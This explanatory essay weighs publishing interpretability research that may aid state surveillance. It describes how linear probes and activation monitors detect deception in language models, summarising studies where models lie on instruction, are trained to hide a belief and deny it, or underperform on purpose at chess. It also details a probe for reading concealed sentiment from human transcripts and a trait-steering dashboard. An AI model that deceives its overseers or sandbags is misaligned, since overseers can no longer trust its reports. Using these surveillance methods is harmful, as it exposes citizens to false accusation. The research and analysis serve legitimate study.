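# Should alignment and interpretability research be published when it also aids state surveillance?

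## The techniques, and what publishing them involves

Alignment is the work of making AI systems do what their designers or users intend and avoid harm. Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a trained model, rather than what it outputs. Researchers in both fields have built lie detectors for language models (the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude) and filters that catch dangerous requests before a chatbot answers them. They publish most of this work, often with the code.

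Some of the methods are dual use, meaning they can serve both beneficial and harmful purposes. A filter that detects requests for help with a cyberattack could, if trained on different examples, detect questions about a banned protest. Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *Position*, a paper for that year's International Conference on Machine Learning, call alignment methods "purpose-agnostic tools" and argue that governments and companies already use them for censorship and manipulation. They do not want alignment research to stop, but if they are right, it is no longer obvious that researchers should publish all of it. Whether they should depends on how much a publication gives a state that it would not otherwise have, and on what the public loses when researchers withhold the work.

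### Activations and probes

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer does arithmetic on the output of the layer below. The numbers the model computes along the way are its activations, which Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes as "long lists of numbers". *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (Azaria and Mitchell, 2023) studies two models, each with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per layer.

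Nobody can read such a list by eye. A probe is a simple classifier, usually a logistic regression, that turns the list into one score for a property the researcher has chosen, such as whether a statement is false or an email is spam.

To build a probe, a researcher first collects and labels texts. Azaria and Mitchell compiled 6,084 short sentences on six topics, making most of the false ones by swapping entries in a table of facts, which gave hydrogen the atomic number 34, for example. Examples of lying are harder to produce than false sentences, because the model must state something false despite having the correct information. Apollo Research's *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025) used a simple set of labelled data, described in *Building Better Deception Probes Using Targeted Instruction Pairs* (2026). The model is told to respond honestly about plain facts, then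 dishonestly, and each response is labelled according to the instruction.

The researcher then runs every text through the model and saves the activations at one layer, often near the middle. Each token produces its own list of activations, so researchers commonly average the lists or keep only the one at the final token, which leaves a single list, x, for each text. This process does not change the model.

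Next comes the fitting. The probe computes

p = sigmoid(w·x + b)

where w is a list of weights as long as x, and w·x means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products. The constant b shifts the total up or down. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), squeezes any number z into the range from 0 to 1, so that p can pass for a probability. A standard optimisation routine adjusts w and b until p comes out high for texts that have the property and low for the rest.

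To turn scores into decisions, the researcher sets a threshold and flags whatever scores above it. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (Moustafa, Feser and Mai, 2026) uses 0.5 by default. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind chose theirs by weighing false alarms against misses. They gave some false alarms the most weight because harmless requests vastly outnumber attacks. A lower threshold catches more real cases but also flags more innocent ones, and mathematics alone can't determine where to set it.

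Last, the researcher tests the probe on texts that weren't used to fit it, preferably texts of a different kind. Azaria and Mitchell trained theirs on five topics and tested it on the sixth.

A toy example with two activations per sentence, instead of thousands, shows how the whole technique works. The sentences follow a template from *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023), but the activations are invented. False sentences have the label 1.

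| Sentence | Label | x | w·x + b | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The city of Tokyo is in Japan. | 0 | (1, 2) | −1 | 0.27 |
| The city of Toronto is in Canada. | 0 | (3, 5) | −2 | 0.12 |
| The city of Hanoi is in Poland. | 1 | (2, 1) | 1 | 0.73 |
| The city of Chicago is in Canada. | 1 | (5, 3) | 2 | 0.88 |

The difference between the two activations separates true sentences from false ones, though neither activation does so alone because the values overlap. With w = (1, −1) and b = 0, the probe's output is above 0.5 for both false sentences and below 0.5 for both true ones. On a graph, the probe is a straight line with the true sentences on one side and the false ones on the other. Marks and Tegmark also use a simpler method that needs no optimisation. They average the activations of each class and subtract one average from the other. Here that gives (1.5, −1.5), which points in the same direction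 as w.

If the probe is then given a new sentence, "The city of Chicago is not in Canada", with activations (4, 2), the score is 0.88 and the probe flags a true sentence as false. It may have learned something like "this city and this country do not belong together", which matched falsehood perfectly in the earlier sentences but fails when a sentence contains "not". The same problem occurs in real models. When Marks and Tegmark plotted the activations of two Llama models in two dimensions, true and false sentences separated clearly within each simple dataset. But in the smaller model, the direction that separated true from false in plain city sentences was roughly at right angles to the direction that did so in their negations.

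*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) stresses that probes find correlations. With thousands of activations to choose from, a probe can easily pick up an accidental correlation. The last step therefore matters a great deal, and a high score on familiar data is weak evidence of how a probe would do on strangers' messages.

### The same procedure on human text

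The formula doesn't depend on who wrote the text. Azaria and Mitchell designed their classifier to score a statement whether the model "reads or generates" it. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, used the same set of probe designs to detect dishonest answers from a Llama model and spam in emails from the Enron corporation. Switching from the first task to the second required new labels and a different model to read the text, but no new method.

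Doing this requires a model's activations, which companies that only sell access to a chatbot do not provide. With an open-weight model such as Llama, people can download the trained parameters and record the activations on their own computers.

However, a probe measures the model's activations, even when a person wrote the text. When a model generates a statement that it has the information to recognise as false, its activations may contain a trace of that information. When it processes a person's statement, its activations can contain only its interpretation of the text and information the model already has about the world. They don't contain the writer's private knowledge unless the text reveals it. A probe will therefore return a score for any human sentence, but experiments are needed to establish whether that score tracks anything about the writer.

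### Monitors, surveillance and censorship

Probes are often part of a monitor, a system that reads the behaviour or text of a model or its users and flags whatever meets a set criterion. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) distinguishes a text monitor, in which another language model reads the conversation, from an activation monitor, in which a probe scores the monitored model's activations as it runs. Kramár and colleagues built an activation monitor to find cyberattack requests among the prompts people write to Gemini, Google's chatbot. Their results informed probes that now classify users' prompts in the live product.

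Probes are attractive mainly because they cost so little. Checking each conversation with a second language model of similar size can double the bill, whereas the probes Kramár and colleagues tested matched or beat the language-model classifiers at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. They got even better results with a cascade, in which the probe classifies requests that score clearly high or low and a language model classifies the uncertain ones in between, about 8% of the total.

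The saving comes from using activations that the chatbot computes anyway when it answers. A company monitoring its own chatbot gets them at no extra cost, as would a government with access to the company's servers. An agency with intercepted emails would have to pay to run a model over each one, and for little more money it could ask the model what the email is about.

A monitor can be used for surveillance or censorship, depending on what happens after it flags something. State surveillance is the collection and analysis of information about people by or for a government, lawful or not. Censorship limits what people can read or say. *Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026) presents a free software library that can run a probe either in the path of the answer, where it can stop the model before the next token, or alongside it, where it can monitor without slowing anything down. If the probe flags text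 by a political criterion, the first setup blocks a forbidden answer, and the user may notice. The second can record the flag under the user's name while the user sees an ordinary reply.

Many states combine censorship with surveillance. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (Hussain, 2026) cites accounts of Russia's Oculus system, which detects banned material to suppress it and also monitors the people who share it. China's Integrated Joint Operations Platform, by contrast, reportedly links identity cards to physical characteristics and checks continually for behaviour that the authorities take as a sign of instability, which it can do without censoring anything.

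Distinguishing censorship from surveillance helps when weighing evidence about alignment research. Training a chatbot to refuse questions about the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre, one of Ball and Hackemann's examples, keeps information from people but does not by itself reveal to the state who asked. Much of their evidence is of this kind, so they make a good case that alignment methods help censors but a weaker one that the methods help with surveillance.

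### What there is to publish

Publishing a probe can mean several things. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) point out that AI researchers can release insights, detailed results, code, datasets, trained networks or easy-to-use tools, and that these help different people to different degrees.

The idea is the smallest of these and the hardest to keep secret. According to Sharkey and colleagues, the idea that a simple classifier can recover a concept from a network's activations has been in print since 2015. A reader who has only the idea still has to find out whether it works, at which layer, and with what data.

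Tyagi and Heimersheim found that when a researcher has ten or fewer examples of what a detector should catch, training it against hundreds of ordinary examples works better on average than training it against an equally small number. They were thinking of AI systems that misbehave very rarely. The advice would also suit anyone looking for something rare in a large amount of ordinary text, although they caution that spam, one of their two tests, is an easy concept for a modern model.

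Negative results are also useful, though less obviously. Moustafa and colleagues report that one of their probes had an AUROC of 0.84 on one kind of lie but 0.13 on another. AUROC is the chance that a detector scores a random positive case above a random negative one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.0. An engineer learns from this result where more work is needed, but a ministry that reads it may decide not to buy, and someone accused by such a detector could show the result to a judge.

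Published code matters less for the probe itself, since any statistics package includes logistic regression. It matters more for the supporting software, which Khatri's library provides. A detailed paper can largely make up for the lack of that software. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) rebuilt the deception probe from the Apollo Research paper on the same open-weight Llama model, checked it against the original results, then fitted versions for two Chinese models.

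Most of the labour goes into the dataset. Sharkey and colleagues note that labelling examples of a single concept may take substantial human effort. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) compares eight earlier linear probes and finds that they differ chiefly in their training data. The largest training set drew on 129,776 responses. A state that wanted a dataset of lies told by suspects or visa applicants would still have to collect it, even if it had a set of lies told by a chatbot on instruction.

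Finally, a trained detector is ready to run, but it works only on one layer of one model. Anthropic's release of a method that turns activations into readable descriptions is about as complete as a release can be. It includes the training code, trained versions for several open models, and a web page where anyone can try the method.

Ovadya and Whittlestone (2019), in *Reducing malicious use of synthetic media research*, sort such releases by whom they might help to do harm. Finished software helps people with little skill or weak motives. Code, data and trained models help those who have some technical ability but lack good researchers. Merely drawing attention to a possibility helps those who had not thought of it. Ovadya and Whittlestone add that wider access is generally impossible to undo. Shevlane and Dafoe argue that publication most helps an actor who is capable enough to apply the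 work but not to have discovered it. States vary widely in this ability, so the same paper may be useless to one security service and very useful to another.

### Four questions for each case

A state's counterfactual gain from a publication is what it can do because the work was published that it could not have done otherwise. Estimating this gain for a particular publication, and weighing it against what would be lost by withholding the work, requires answering four questions.

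1. Does the method work on people? A detector that performs well on a chatbot's lies may be no better than a coin toss on a human's. A state can still do harm with a bad detector if it believes the scores, so failure here does not close the matter.

2. Does the state gain anything it lacked? It may have an equivalent tool already, or the staff to build one, or a supplier who will sell it one. It may also lack something that no paper contains, such as labelled data or access to the conversations.

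3. Would withholding the work prevent that gain? Another group may be about to publish the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe think researchers should leave that excuse out of the decision and ask what they would want the whole field to do, which is sound advice for setting a norm. It does not tell a single team how much its own silence would achieve.

4. What is lost by withholding it? Other researchers lose the chance to check the method and build on it, and people on the receiving end lose a way to learn how it works and how often it errs. Shevlane and Dafoe's own framework counts only the effects on misuse and defence, and they say plainly that the wider benefits of open science, civilian control over research among them, could outweigh a loss on that narrower account.

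## Lie detectors for AI models applied to human statements

Researchers hope that lie detectors for language models will catch AI systems that hide what they are doing. A border agency or a secret police force would like lie detectors that work on people. Psychologists have long collected recordings of volunteers lying on request, so there is some evidence on whether the methods developed for AI models also work on humans. The detectors have a mixed record even on AI models, which are easier to test than people.

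### How well they work on AI

In February 2025 Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models, described probes for detecting deception in Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. The team set the threshold so that a probe would flag about 1% of ordinary chat answers unrelated to deception, and reported that their main probe then caught at least 96% of the model's deceptive answers.

In *Did you lie?*, a study from the UK's AI Security Institute, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) could reproduce that figure only by copying an apparent mistake in the released code. The code set the threshold using individual token scores pooled from all the chats, but the written method first averages the token scores within each answer. When they followed the written method, the catch rate on a set of role-playing scenarios fell from 96% to 73.2%. They could find the discrepancy only because the code was public.

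Apollo Research also reported other failures. The probe sometimes flagged the model's honest confession to an earlier deception, and it may partly detect text about deception rather than deceptive text. A detector with the same flaw could flag a witness for describing someone else's fraud. The best probes also did only about as well as GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, did by reading the transcript, although the team had put more work into the probes.

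Cooney and colleagues then tested four detectors on 31 open-weight models. The first was Apollo's type of probe. The second was a new probe that read the activations as the model answered the follow-up question "did you lie?" The third asked the model 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions and looked for a pattern in how strongly the model leaned towards yes. The fourth was a separate model, GPT-5.5 Pro, which read the whole conversation, including the reasoning that many models write out before they answer.

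In this round the models lied on instruction, mostly about trivia. All four detectors tended to work better on more capable models, which is encouraging for AI safety. But lying on instruction is an easy case compared with the worrying one, in which a model conceals an aim it picked up in training.

To imitate that, Cooney and colleagues trained 13 models to hide something. One treats the user as a woman. When asked to translate "I went to the bakery" into French, it uses the feminine ending and cites the user's sex in its written reasoning. But when asked directly, it denies having any information about the user's gender. The researchers scored the detectors by balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of lies flagged and the share of honest answers not flagged. Guessing scores 0.5.

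| Detector | Models told to lie | Models trained to hide something |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo-style probe | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| "Did you lie?" probe | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

The model that read the written reasoning scored highest on the trained models, at 0.82. But the researchers had kept only training examples in which the hidden belief appeared in the reasoning, so the test favoured any detector that could read that reasoning.

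The Apollo-style probe still had an AUROC of 0.75 on the trained models, meaning that it scored a randomly chosen lie above a randomly chosen honest answer about 75% of the time, but a threshold set on ordinary chat was wrong for the new material. Anyone using such a probe in a new setting needs labelled examples from that setting to reset the threshold, and labelled examples of real lies are the hardest thing to get.

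Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, found a similar drop when they used further training instead of a probe. They trained Google's Gemma 3 models on labelled transcripts to judge whether a given statement was a lie. On kinds of lie included in the training data, AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95. On new kinds it reached only 0.70 to 0.75, barely better than asking the model without the extra training. The detectors carried over between kinds of lie that were similar on the surface. For example, a detector trained on models that falsely claimed they couldn't draw pictures with text characters also caught models that deliberately played bad chess, since both involve pretending to be unable to do something. Detectors trained on factual lies did not carry over to role-play.

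*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* offers one explanation, which is that the probes detect rule-breaking instead of lying, because the two go together in most training data. In one example, a model is asked for 7 + 6 and told to put the answer in square brackets. It is then given a correct answer in round brackets and a wrong answer in square ones. Nearly all the earlier probes scored below chance on such questions, because they rated the wrong answer that followed the instruction as more honest than the correct answer that broke it. A new probe, trained on data that separated lying from rule-breaking, passed the test, so the problem can be fixed once someone has noticed it. The researchers expect that other accidental correlations remain.

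### What a tester of people lacks

Even these mixed results come from conditions no interrogator could match. Researchers testing an AI model can read the activations of the model that is lying, but an interrogator who applies a probe to a transcript of a person's statements can read only the activations of the model processing it.

Someone testing an AI model can also check what it believes. Hopkins and colleagues asked each model a question neutrally, then asked it again under pressure, for example by telling the model that it was a publicist with a reputation to protect. They treated a contradiction between the two answers as a possible lie. Cooney and colleagues checked beliefs indirectly, using tasks such as the French translation, where a hidden belief affects the answer without being asked about. An interrogator can try both methods on a suspect, but a suspect who expects them can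 prepare, and will remember the first answer when asked again.

Checks on whether a statement is a lie are unreliable even when the speaker is an AI model. About a quarter of the labels in Hopkins and colleagues' dataset changed when another model reviewed them. An automated check by Cooney and colleagues disagreed with 34% of the labels that marked an answer as a lie in one earlier dataset. If researchers who can read a model's activations and reasoning still disagree about whether it lied, police officers labelling old interviews will do worse.

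Researchers can also collect thousands of lies from a model because they can restart it with no memory of the previous attempt, which is impossible with a person. Hopkins and colleagues gathered about 200,000 labelled examples. Cooney and colleagues fitted new probes for every model they tested, so each detector was tailored to a single subject. A detector for people normally has to work on someone it wasn't trained on, unless an agency already holds statements by that person that it has established to be true or false.

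### A probe on human transcripts

In August 2026 the blogger philosophybear tested how much such statements would help. The test used the Miami University Deception Detection Database, or MU3D, a set of videos that psychologists made with 80 volunteers, 20 each of black men, black women, white men and white women. Each volunteer thought of one person they liked and one they disliked, then made four statements, one true and one false about their feelings toward each person. *Automated Deception Detection from Videos* (2023) gives the statements' average length as about 36 seconds.

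MU3D is much more uniform than most deception datasets because all the speakers talk about the same topic. Even so, people who watched the videos judged only 51.8% of the statements correctly, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

Philosophybear used only the transcripts and ran them through Ministral-3-8B, a small open-weight model, in a version trained only to predict the next word. Philosophybear then trained one logistic regression on the model's averaged middle-layer activations to tell true statements from false ones among the positive statements, and another to do so among the negative statements. Each regression was trained on seven-eighths of the speakers and tested on the remaining eighth, in rotation, so no speaker was in both the training and test data in the same round.

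The probe classified 238 of 318 statements (74.8%) correctly. One volunteer's positive statements were unusable because of a file error. Philosophybear then made the task easier in two steps and, for comparison, ran a much simpler classifier based only on how often each word occurs.

| Task | Probe on activations | Word frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| Judge one statement | 74.8% | 67.3% |
| Pick the lie from two statements by one speaker | 87.4% | 76.7% |
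| The same, with two further labelled statements by that speaker | 94.3% | 85.4% |

In the paired version, the probe receives two statements by the same speaker, both positive or both negative, exactly one of which is false. It then picks the one more likely to be a lie. This keeps differences between speakers from affecting the result. For example, a person who naturally gushes sounds warm in both statements, so the warmth cancels out.

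Much of the improvement comes from the change of task. Suppose the scores of true and false statements form two bell curves of equal width. A detector that is right about single statements 74.8% of the time should pick the lie from a pair about 83% of the time, even if the two statements come from strangers. (The calculation is Φ(√2 × Φ⁻¹(0.748)), where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given point.) On that assumption, about eight of the thirteen percentage points between 74.8% and 87.4% require no information about the speaker.

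The last step does use such information. To judge a speaker's two positive statements, the method also takes the same speaker's two negative statements, already labelled true and false. It subtracts the activations of the true one from those of the false one, which gives a list of differences, d, showing how this person's language shifts in a lie. It then takes the difference D between the two statements in question and computes

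proj = (D·d) / ‖d‖

where ‖d‖ is the length of d. The result measures how far the two statements differ along the speaker's personal direction. A second regression combines it with the original probe's preference. This version was right on 149 pairs out of 158, or 94.3%.

Philosophybear calls that last figure provisional, because the labels might leak the answer. A speaker's four statements concern only two people. If it is possible to tell from the activations that the negative statement labelled as a lie is about Bob, then the speaker likes Bob, and a positive statement about Bob must be true. The method would then reach the answer by logic, without detecting anything in the speaker's manner. To check for this, the blogger tried using the activations to match statements about the same person. This worked for 21 of 79 speakers, fewer than the roughly 26 expected by chance. The result is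 reassuring, but it rules out only one way of matching the statements.

### Feelings rather than lies

The experiment's most informative result is that a version of the probe trained on positive statements did significantly worse than chance on negative ones. If the probe had detected a general sign of lying, it should have worked on both.

The activations seem to encode how warmly the speaker feels. Real praise scores warmest, followed by false praise, false criticism, and real criticism. Lies are therefore the cooler of the positive statements but the warmer of the negative ones, so a rule for spotting lies learned on one group gives the wrong answer on the other. Philosophybear describes the result as a sentiment detector that works even when people try to hide their sentiment.

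This makes it useless for checking an alibi. It might suit a government that wants to find out who secretly dislikes it, because the inspector already has the claim ("I support the party") and needs only to estimate how sincere it is. The blogger names extracting people's real feelings about a person or institution as one of the technology's main authoritarian uses.

Nobody has shown that the result for statements about acquaintances also holds for statements about rulers. The volunteers in MU3D had little at stake and chose their own words. People who praise a leader out of fear may stick to official phrases, which would give the probe less information. But an agency could collect far more text than four short statements per person, and philosophybear suspects that the method would improve with more data.

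It also isn't clear how much of the probe's accuracy comes from the activations. When philosophybear showed the pairs to ChatGPT 5.6 Sol, a far larger model, and asked which statement was false, it got 69.2% right, compared with the probe's 87.4%. In *Theory-Guided Deception Detection*, Markowitz and Levine (2026) asked four other language models to judge single statements from five datasets. The models were right 54.6% of the time overall and between about 50% and 54% of the time on the MU3D statements. The probe had learned from labelled MU3D examples and these chatbots had not, so the results don't show that language models contain information about people that they can't put into words. The word-frequency classifier, which had the same training as the probe, also beat ChatGPT on the pairs, at 76.7%. The fairest estimate of what the activations add is the gap between the probe and this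 classifier, 7 to 11 percentage points.

The probe's accuracy may also differ between groups. In the paired task, it was right on 74 of 80 pairs from women and 65 of 79 from men, and on 73 of 79 pairs from white speakers and 66 of 80 from black speakers. Neither difference is statistically significant in so small a sample, and the rates of false accusation on single statements were similar. A police force would need to test for such differences on far more than 80 volunteers before using the method.

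### The decision to publish

The blogger philosophybear thought the result harmful but published it anyway as "my attempt at a fire alarm", much as researchers had earlier published face-recognition studies as warnings. The blogger argues that intelligence agencies, start-ups and linguists are already working on the problem with more data and computing power, so a hobbyist's experiment is unlikely to teach them anything, while the public doesn't realise how much feeling ordinary writing reveals. The jump from 75% to 94% is a vivid illustration. The blogger expects lie detection to strengthen the powerful more than it helps ordinary people to check on them, and hopes that an early warning will allow time for controls.

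Philosophybear acknowledges a small chance that the post would advance the field, having found no earlier work that combined a trained classifier with either the paired comparison or a speaker's other statements. The post still includes full instructions, including the layer, the regression settings and the one faulty record to leave out. Philosophybear explains that sceptics should be able to check the claim, and that anyone competent could reconstruct the steps from the description in an afternoon.

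That seems right about the instructions. The model, the dataset and the regression were already available, and the steps that might be new are simple enough to describe in a sentence. Withholding those steps would have meant withholding the results too, or at least any account of how they were obtained. The details also let other researchers test whether the 94.3% comes from a leak. The replication of Apollo's probe shows how far a headline figure can fall when others check it.

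Philosophybear thinks that an agency could often get the labelled statements it would need, for example by inducing a suspect to make statements it can check. That is plausible for one suspect in custody, but it would be an enormous job for a million citizens, and the post describes no way to make it easier.

The blogger's case for publishing is weaker on whether the post works as a warning. A warning works only if readers fear the right thing, and the easiest phrase to remember from the post, "94% accurate lie detector", is untrue. The post says several times that the method does not detect lies in general, but an official who half remembers the number may buy a product advertised as 94% accurate.

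### Twenty-five years of lie detection from text

The probe's 74.8% on single statements is close to the average for software that detects human lies from words alone. Loconte, Festor and colleagues (2026), in *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection*, reviewed 289 reports on such software and pooled the results of 3,653 classifiers. After adjusting for datasets with unequal numbers of truths and lies, they found an average accuracy of 74.4%.

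Methods in which trained people code each statement by hand for details or signs of real memory reach about 70% accuracy. Loconte and colleagues infer a ceiling of 70–75%, which 25 years of progress in computing has hardly raised. Replacing simple language statistics with embeddings, the lists of numbers that language models use to represent meaning, added 1.5 percentage points. Compared with traditional statistical classifiers, language models trained further on labelled lies did 3.5 points better, and large language models, mostly just asked for a verdict, did 1.2 points worse.

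This is strong evidence against the claims of anyone who sells a chatbot as a lie detector, but weaker evidence about probes. The researchers searched the literature in March 2025, and according to philosophybear, hardly anyone in the field had tried regressions on a model's middle layers. A new method could still exceed the limit observed across older ones.

The 74.4% figure may also be too high. Only about an eighth of the reports used lies that the researchers could verify, for instance by comparing a speaker's description of a video with the video itself. More than 40% dealt with fake reviews. In the most popular dataset of these, the genuine reviews came from TripAdvisor and paid online workers wrote the fakes, so a classifier can score well by telling travellers from paid writers. Fewer than a quarter of the classifiers were tested on a dataset other than the one they were trained on.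 Those that were tested this way were up to 4.7 points less accurate on average, and some earlier studies found that accuracy fell to chance when the subject of the lies changed. Detectors for AI models fail in the same way, which suggests that the problem comes as much from how people collect examples of lying as from the speaker.

As a remedy, Loconte and colleagues propose merging the existing collections into one large multilingual corpus and training a general model of deception on it, for others to adapt. This bears more directly on state surveillance than any single probe, because it would give a security service the labelled lies it lacks and a model ready for use. The corpus would also be the best way to show that a commercial product doesn't work, so whoever builds it will have to decide who gets access.

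### What 75% means in a screening

The usefulness of a test that is 75% accurate depends on how many of the people tested are lying. Suppose a government questions 10,000 employees, of whom 1% lie, and its test is right 75% of the time on both liars and truthful people. Philosophybear's probe is about this accurate on single statements. It wrongly flagged 40 of the 159 true ones and missed about as many of the false ones.

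There are 100 liars, and the test flags 75 of them. There are 9,900 truthful people, and the test flags a quarter of them, which is 2,475. Of the 2,550 people under suspicion, then, 97% told the truth. As a formula, the share of flagged people who really lied is

(0.75 × 0.01) / (0.75 × 0.01 + 0.25 × 0.99) ≈ 0.029

Changing only the proportion of liars changes the picture completely.

| Liars among 10,000 people | Liars flagged | Truthful people flagged | Share of flagged people who lied |
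|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (1%) | 75 | 2,475 | 3% |
| 1,000 (10%) | 750 | 2,250 | 25% |
| 5,000 (50%) | 3,750 | 1,250 | 75% |

A flag from this test triples the odds that someone is lying, whatever the odds were before. That may help a detective who already has good reason to suspect one of two people. In mass screening, where almost everyone is honest, a flagged person is still very unlikely to be lying. In the 1% case, the test would have to wrongly flag no more than about one truthful person in 130, rather than one in four, for even half of its flags to be correct.

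Most classifiers don't adjust well for how rare lies are. Loconte and colleagues estimate that when 90% of statements belong to one class, the average classifier is right 83.6% of the time. A program that always chose the more common class would be right 90% of the time.

The 87.4% and 94.3% figures cannot replace 75% in this calculation. Every pair in those tasks contained exactly one lie, so the probe always picked one statement as the lie. If an agency ran the same procedure on two statements from each of the 10,000 employees, it would flag one statement per person as the more likely lie, and so accuse all 9,900 honest people. Like an AUROC, the paired figures measure only ranking, so they don't give a false alarm rate. To get one, an agency would have to set a threshold for how different a new statement must be from a person's known truths before it counts as suspicious, then test it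 on people who were not lying. Philosophybear's experiment did not include such a test.

A 75% test can still be useful to some states. If the government in the example questioned only the 2,550 people the test flagged, it would investigate about a quarter of its staff and reach three-quarters of the liars. A court should throw out such evidence, but a security service that doesn't mind harassing 2,475 innocent people might consider the test worth using.

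### The Pentagon's polygraph

The United States already uses polygraphs to screen people on a large scale, although courts distrust the test. A polygraph records signs such as breathing, blood pressure and sweating while an examiner asks questions. According to the Federation of American Scientists (2012), the Department of Defense carried out more than 43,000 polygraph examinations in one year, more than twice as many as a decade earlier. Most were for hiring or routine rechecks of employees.

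The Pentagon has been trying to modernise its polygraph testing. *Has the Pentagon given up on AI polygraph analysis of trustworthiness?* (Sternstein, 2026) cites declassified slides and earlier official statements indicating that, as of July 2026, the Pentagon was preparing AI tools to estimate trustworthiness from people's words, voices and faces. The slides also described models that would search spoken and written language for patterns of "deceptive speech".

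The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which vets people for security clearances, gave a narrower account after Defense News asked about criticism from lawyers and scientists. It said that active research in its polygraph programme does not involve generative AI, large language models, coding of facial expressions, or analysis of voices or fleeting "micro-expressions". The department will "continue to monitor" such technologies in case they become useful.

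Sternstein points out that the agency did not address the other language models in the slides, which were meant to find deceptive speech. That is a large omission, because a deception detector doesn't have to be a large language model. A classifier based on word frequencies is plainly not one, and on the MU3D transcripts it came within 8 points of the probe on single statements. Read literally, the agency's reply is compatible with continued work on that kind of tool, though it is not evidence that any such work is going on.

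Research on AI safety has contributed little to the programme, whatever it now contains. The slides describe plans that were under way by July, before philosophybear ran the MU3D experiment. Biometric Update's *Eye movement deception detection studied as part of Pentagon's vetting modernization* reports that the same agency has also been evaluating commercial systems that look for deception in eye movements, at the request of Congress, which added $3 million for this in fiscal 2023. The agency already has suppliers and its own budget, so it gains little from another paper on probes.

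But a lie detector may be useful to an agency even if it is inaccurate. When a polygraph chart shows a strong reaction, the examiner asks the person to explain it, and many people then volunteer damaging information about themselves, according to the Federation of American Scientists. These confessions depend on the person believing that the machine might be right, whether or not it is. A commentary in Defense One (2025) gives examples of these admissions, including undeclared relationships and drug use decades ago. It adds that agencies have halted clearances after strong reactions to a question even when no disqualifying conduct came to light.

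Polygraphs put the same pressure on people who talk to journalists. The results are usually inadmissible in court, but George Maschke, a former Army interrogator who now campaigns against the test, told NewsNation (*Pentagon is the latest agency to announce a leak investigation*) that officials have used it since the 1990s to scare sources away from reporters. *Pentagon Polygraphs 50 Officers and Fires Its Own Journalists* (Shalev, 2026) cites a New York Times report that investigators tested about 50 officers of the Pentagon's Joint Staff in August 2026 to find out who had told the press about missile shortages.

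An AI score could serve the same purpose with less effort, since software can score any email or interview without sensors or an appointment. The score would also be easy to adjust. Markowitz and Levine gave their language models instructions based on seven different theories of lying. Using the theory that liars avoid details anyone could check, the models classified 32% of the statements as truthful. Using the theory that most people are honest most of the time, they classified 88% as truthful. Accuracy hardly changed, at 55% and 58%. An agency could therefore choose how many people to accuse by choosing a theory, and describe either version as scientific.

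Withholding research would do little to stop examiners from bluffing with a lie detector, because the bluff doesn't require a working method. Publishing error rates makes the bluff less effective. An employee who has read that the test wrongly flags a quarter of truthful statements has a reason to stay calm when the examiner mentions an anomaly.

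## Probes that read personal traits, and the step to reading brains

On the MU3D transcripts, philosophybear's probe mostly detected how speakers felt about someone. Other probes estimate a writer's age, gender, schooling or class. A state that wants to sort its population might prefer those estimates to a judgment about whether a sentence is a lie, but researchers built the best-known set of these probes to help ordinary users.

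In 2023 the computer scientist Fernanda Viégas asked ChatGPT, in Portuguese, what to wear to a formal work event. It recommended a suit and addressed her as a man, then switched to feminine forms when she suggested a dress. Weaver (2025) recounts in *Inside the Black Box* that Viégas and Martin Wattenberg, who lead a lab together at Harvard, began to wonder whether the chatbot had an internal model of its user's gender. Their group later built a chatbot with a side panel that shows the user's apparent age, gender, education and socioeconomic status, and updates as the chat goes on.

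### How the dashboard works

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) needed conversations labelled with facts about the user to train the probes in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*. They couldn't find suitable ones from real people, so they had two language models, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, write 13,900 conversations with imaginary users. In a typical prompt, they told the model that the user was male and asked for a chat that reflected this. They checked the labels by having GPT-4 predict the trait from each finished chat. Its prediction matched the label in 88% of the chats written for age, 93% for gender and 95% for socioeconomic status.

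The probes read the activations of a Llama 2 chat model with 13 billion parameters. After the user's last message, the researchers appended an unfinished sentence in the chatbot's voice, such as "I think the gender of this user is", and recorded the 5,120 activations at its final token. They fitted a logistic regression for each category. On chats held back from training, the best probes were right 98% of the time for age, 94% for gender, 96% for education and 97% for socioeconomic status.

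Users can also change the panel's settings. The software then alters the activations while the model is answering:

x′ = x + N·v

Here x is the list of activations, v is the list of weights from a probe for the chosen trait, and N sets how hard to push. The researchers trained a second set of probes for steering, without the appended sentence, because those steered the model better. They tried 30 questions per trait and got two answers to each by pushing the model in opposite directions. GPT-4 correctly matched the answers to the two kinds of user in at least 93% of cases. In one example, the chatbot first offered direct and connecting flights to Hawaii. When the researchers steered it toward a user of low socioeconomic status, it replied that there were no direct flights.

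Nineteen people tried the dashboard while asking for advice on a party outfit, a trip and an exercise plan. After six turns of conversation, it was right about their age, gender and education 78% of the time on average. Always displaying "adult woman with a college education" would have been right at least 82% of the time, because all 19 had a college degree, 11 were women, and at least 17 fell into the dashboard's "adult" category, which runs from 18 to 64. Over all turns, the dashboard was also less accurate for women (58.6%) than for men (70.4%).

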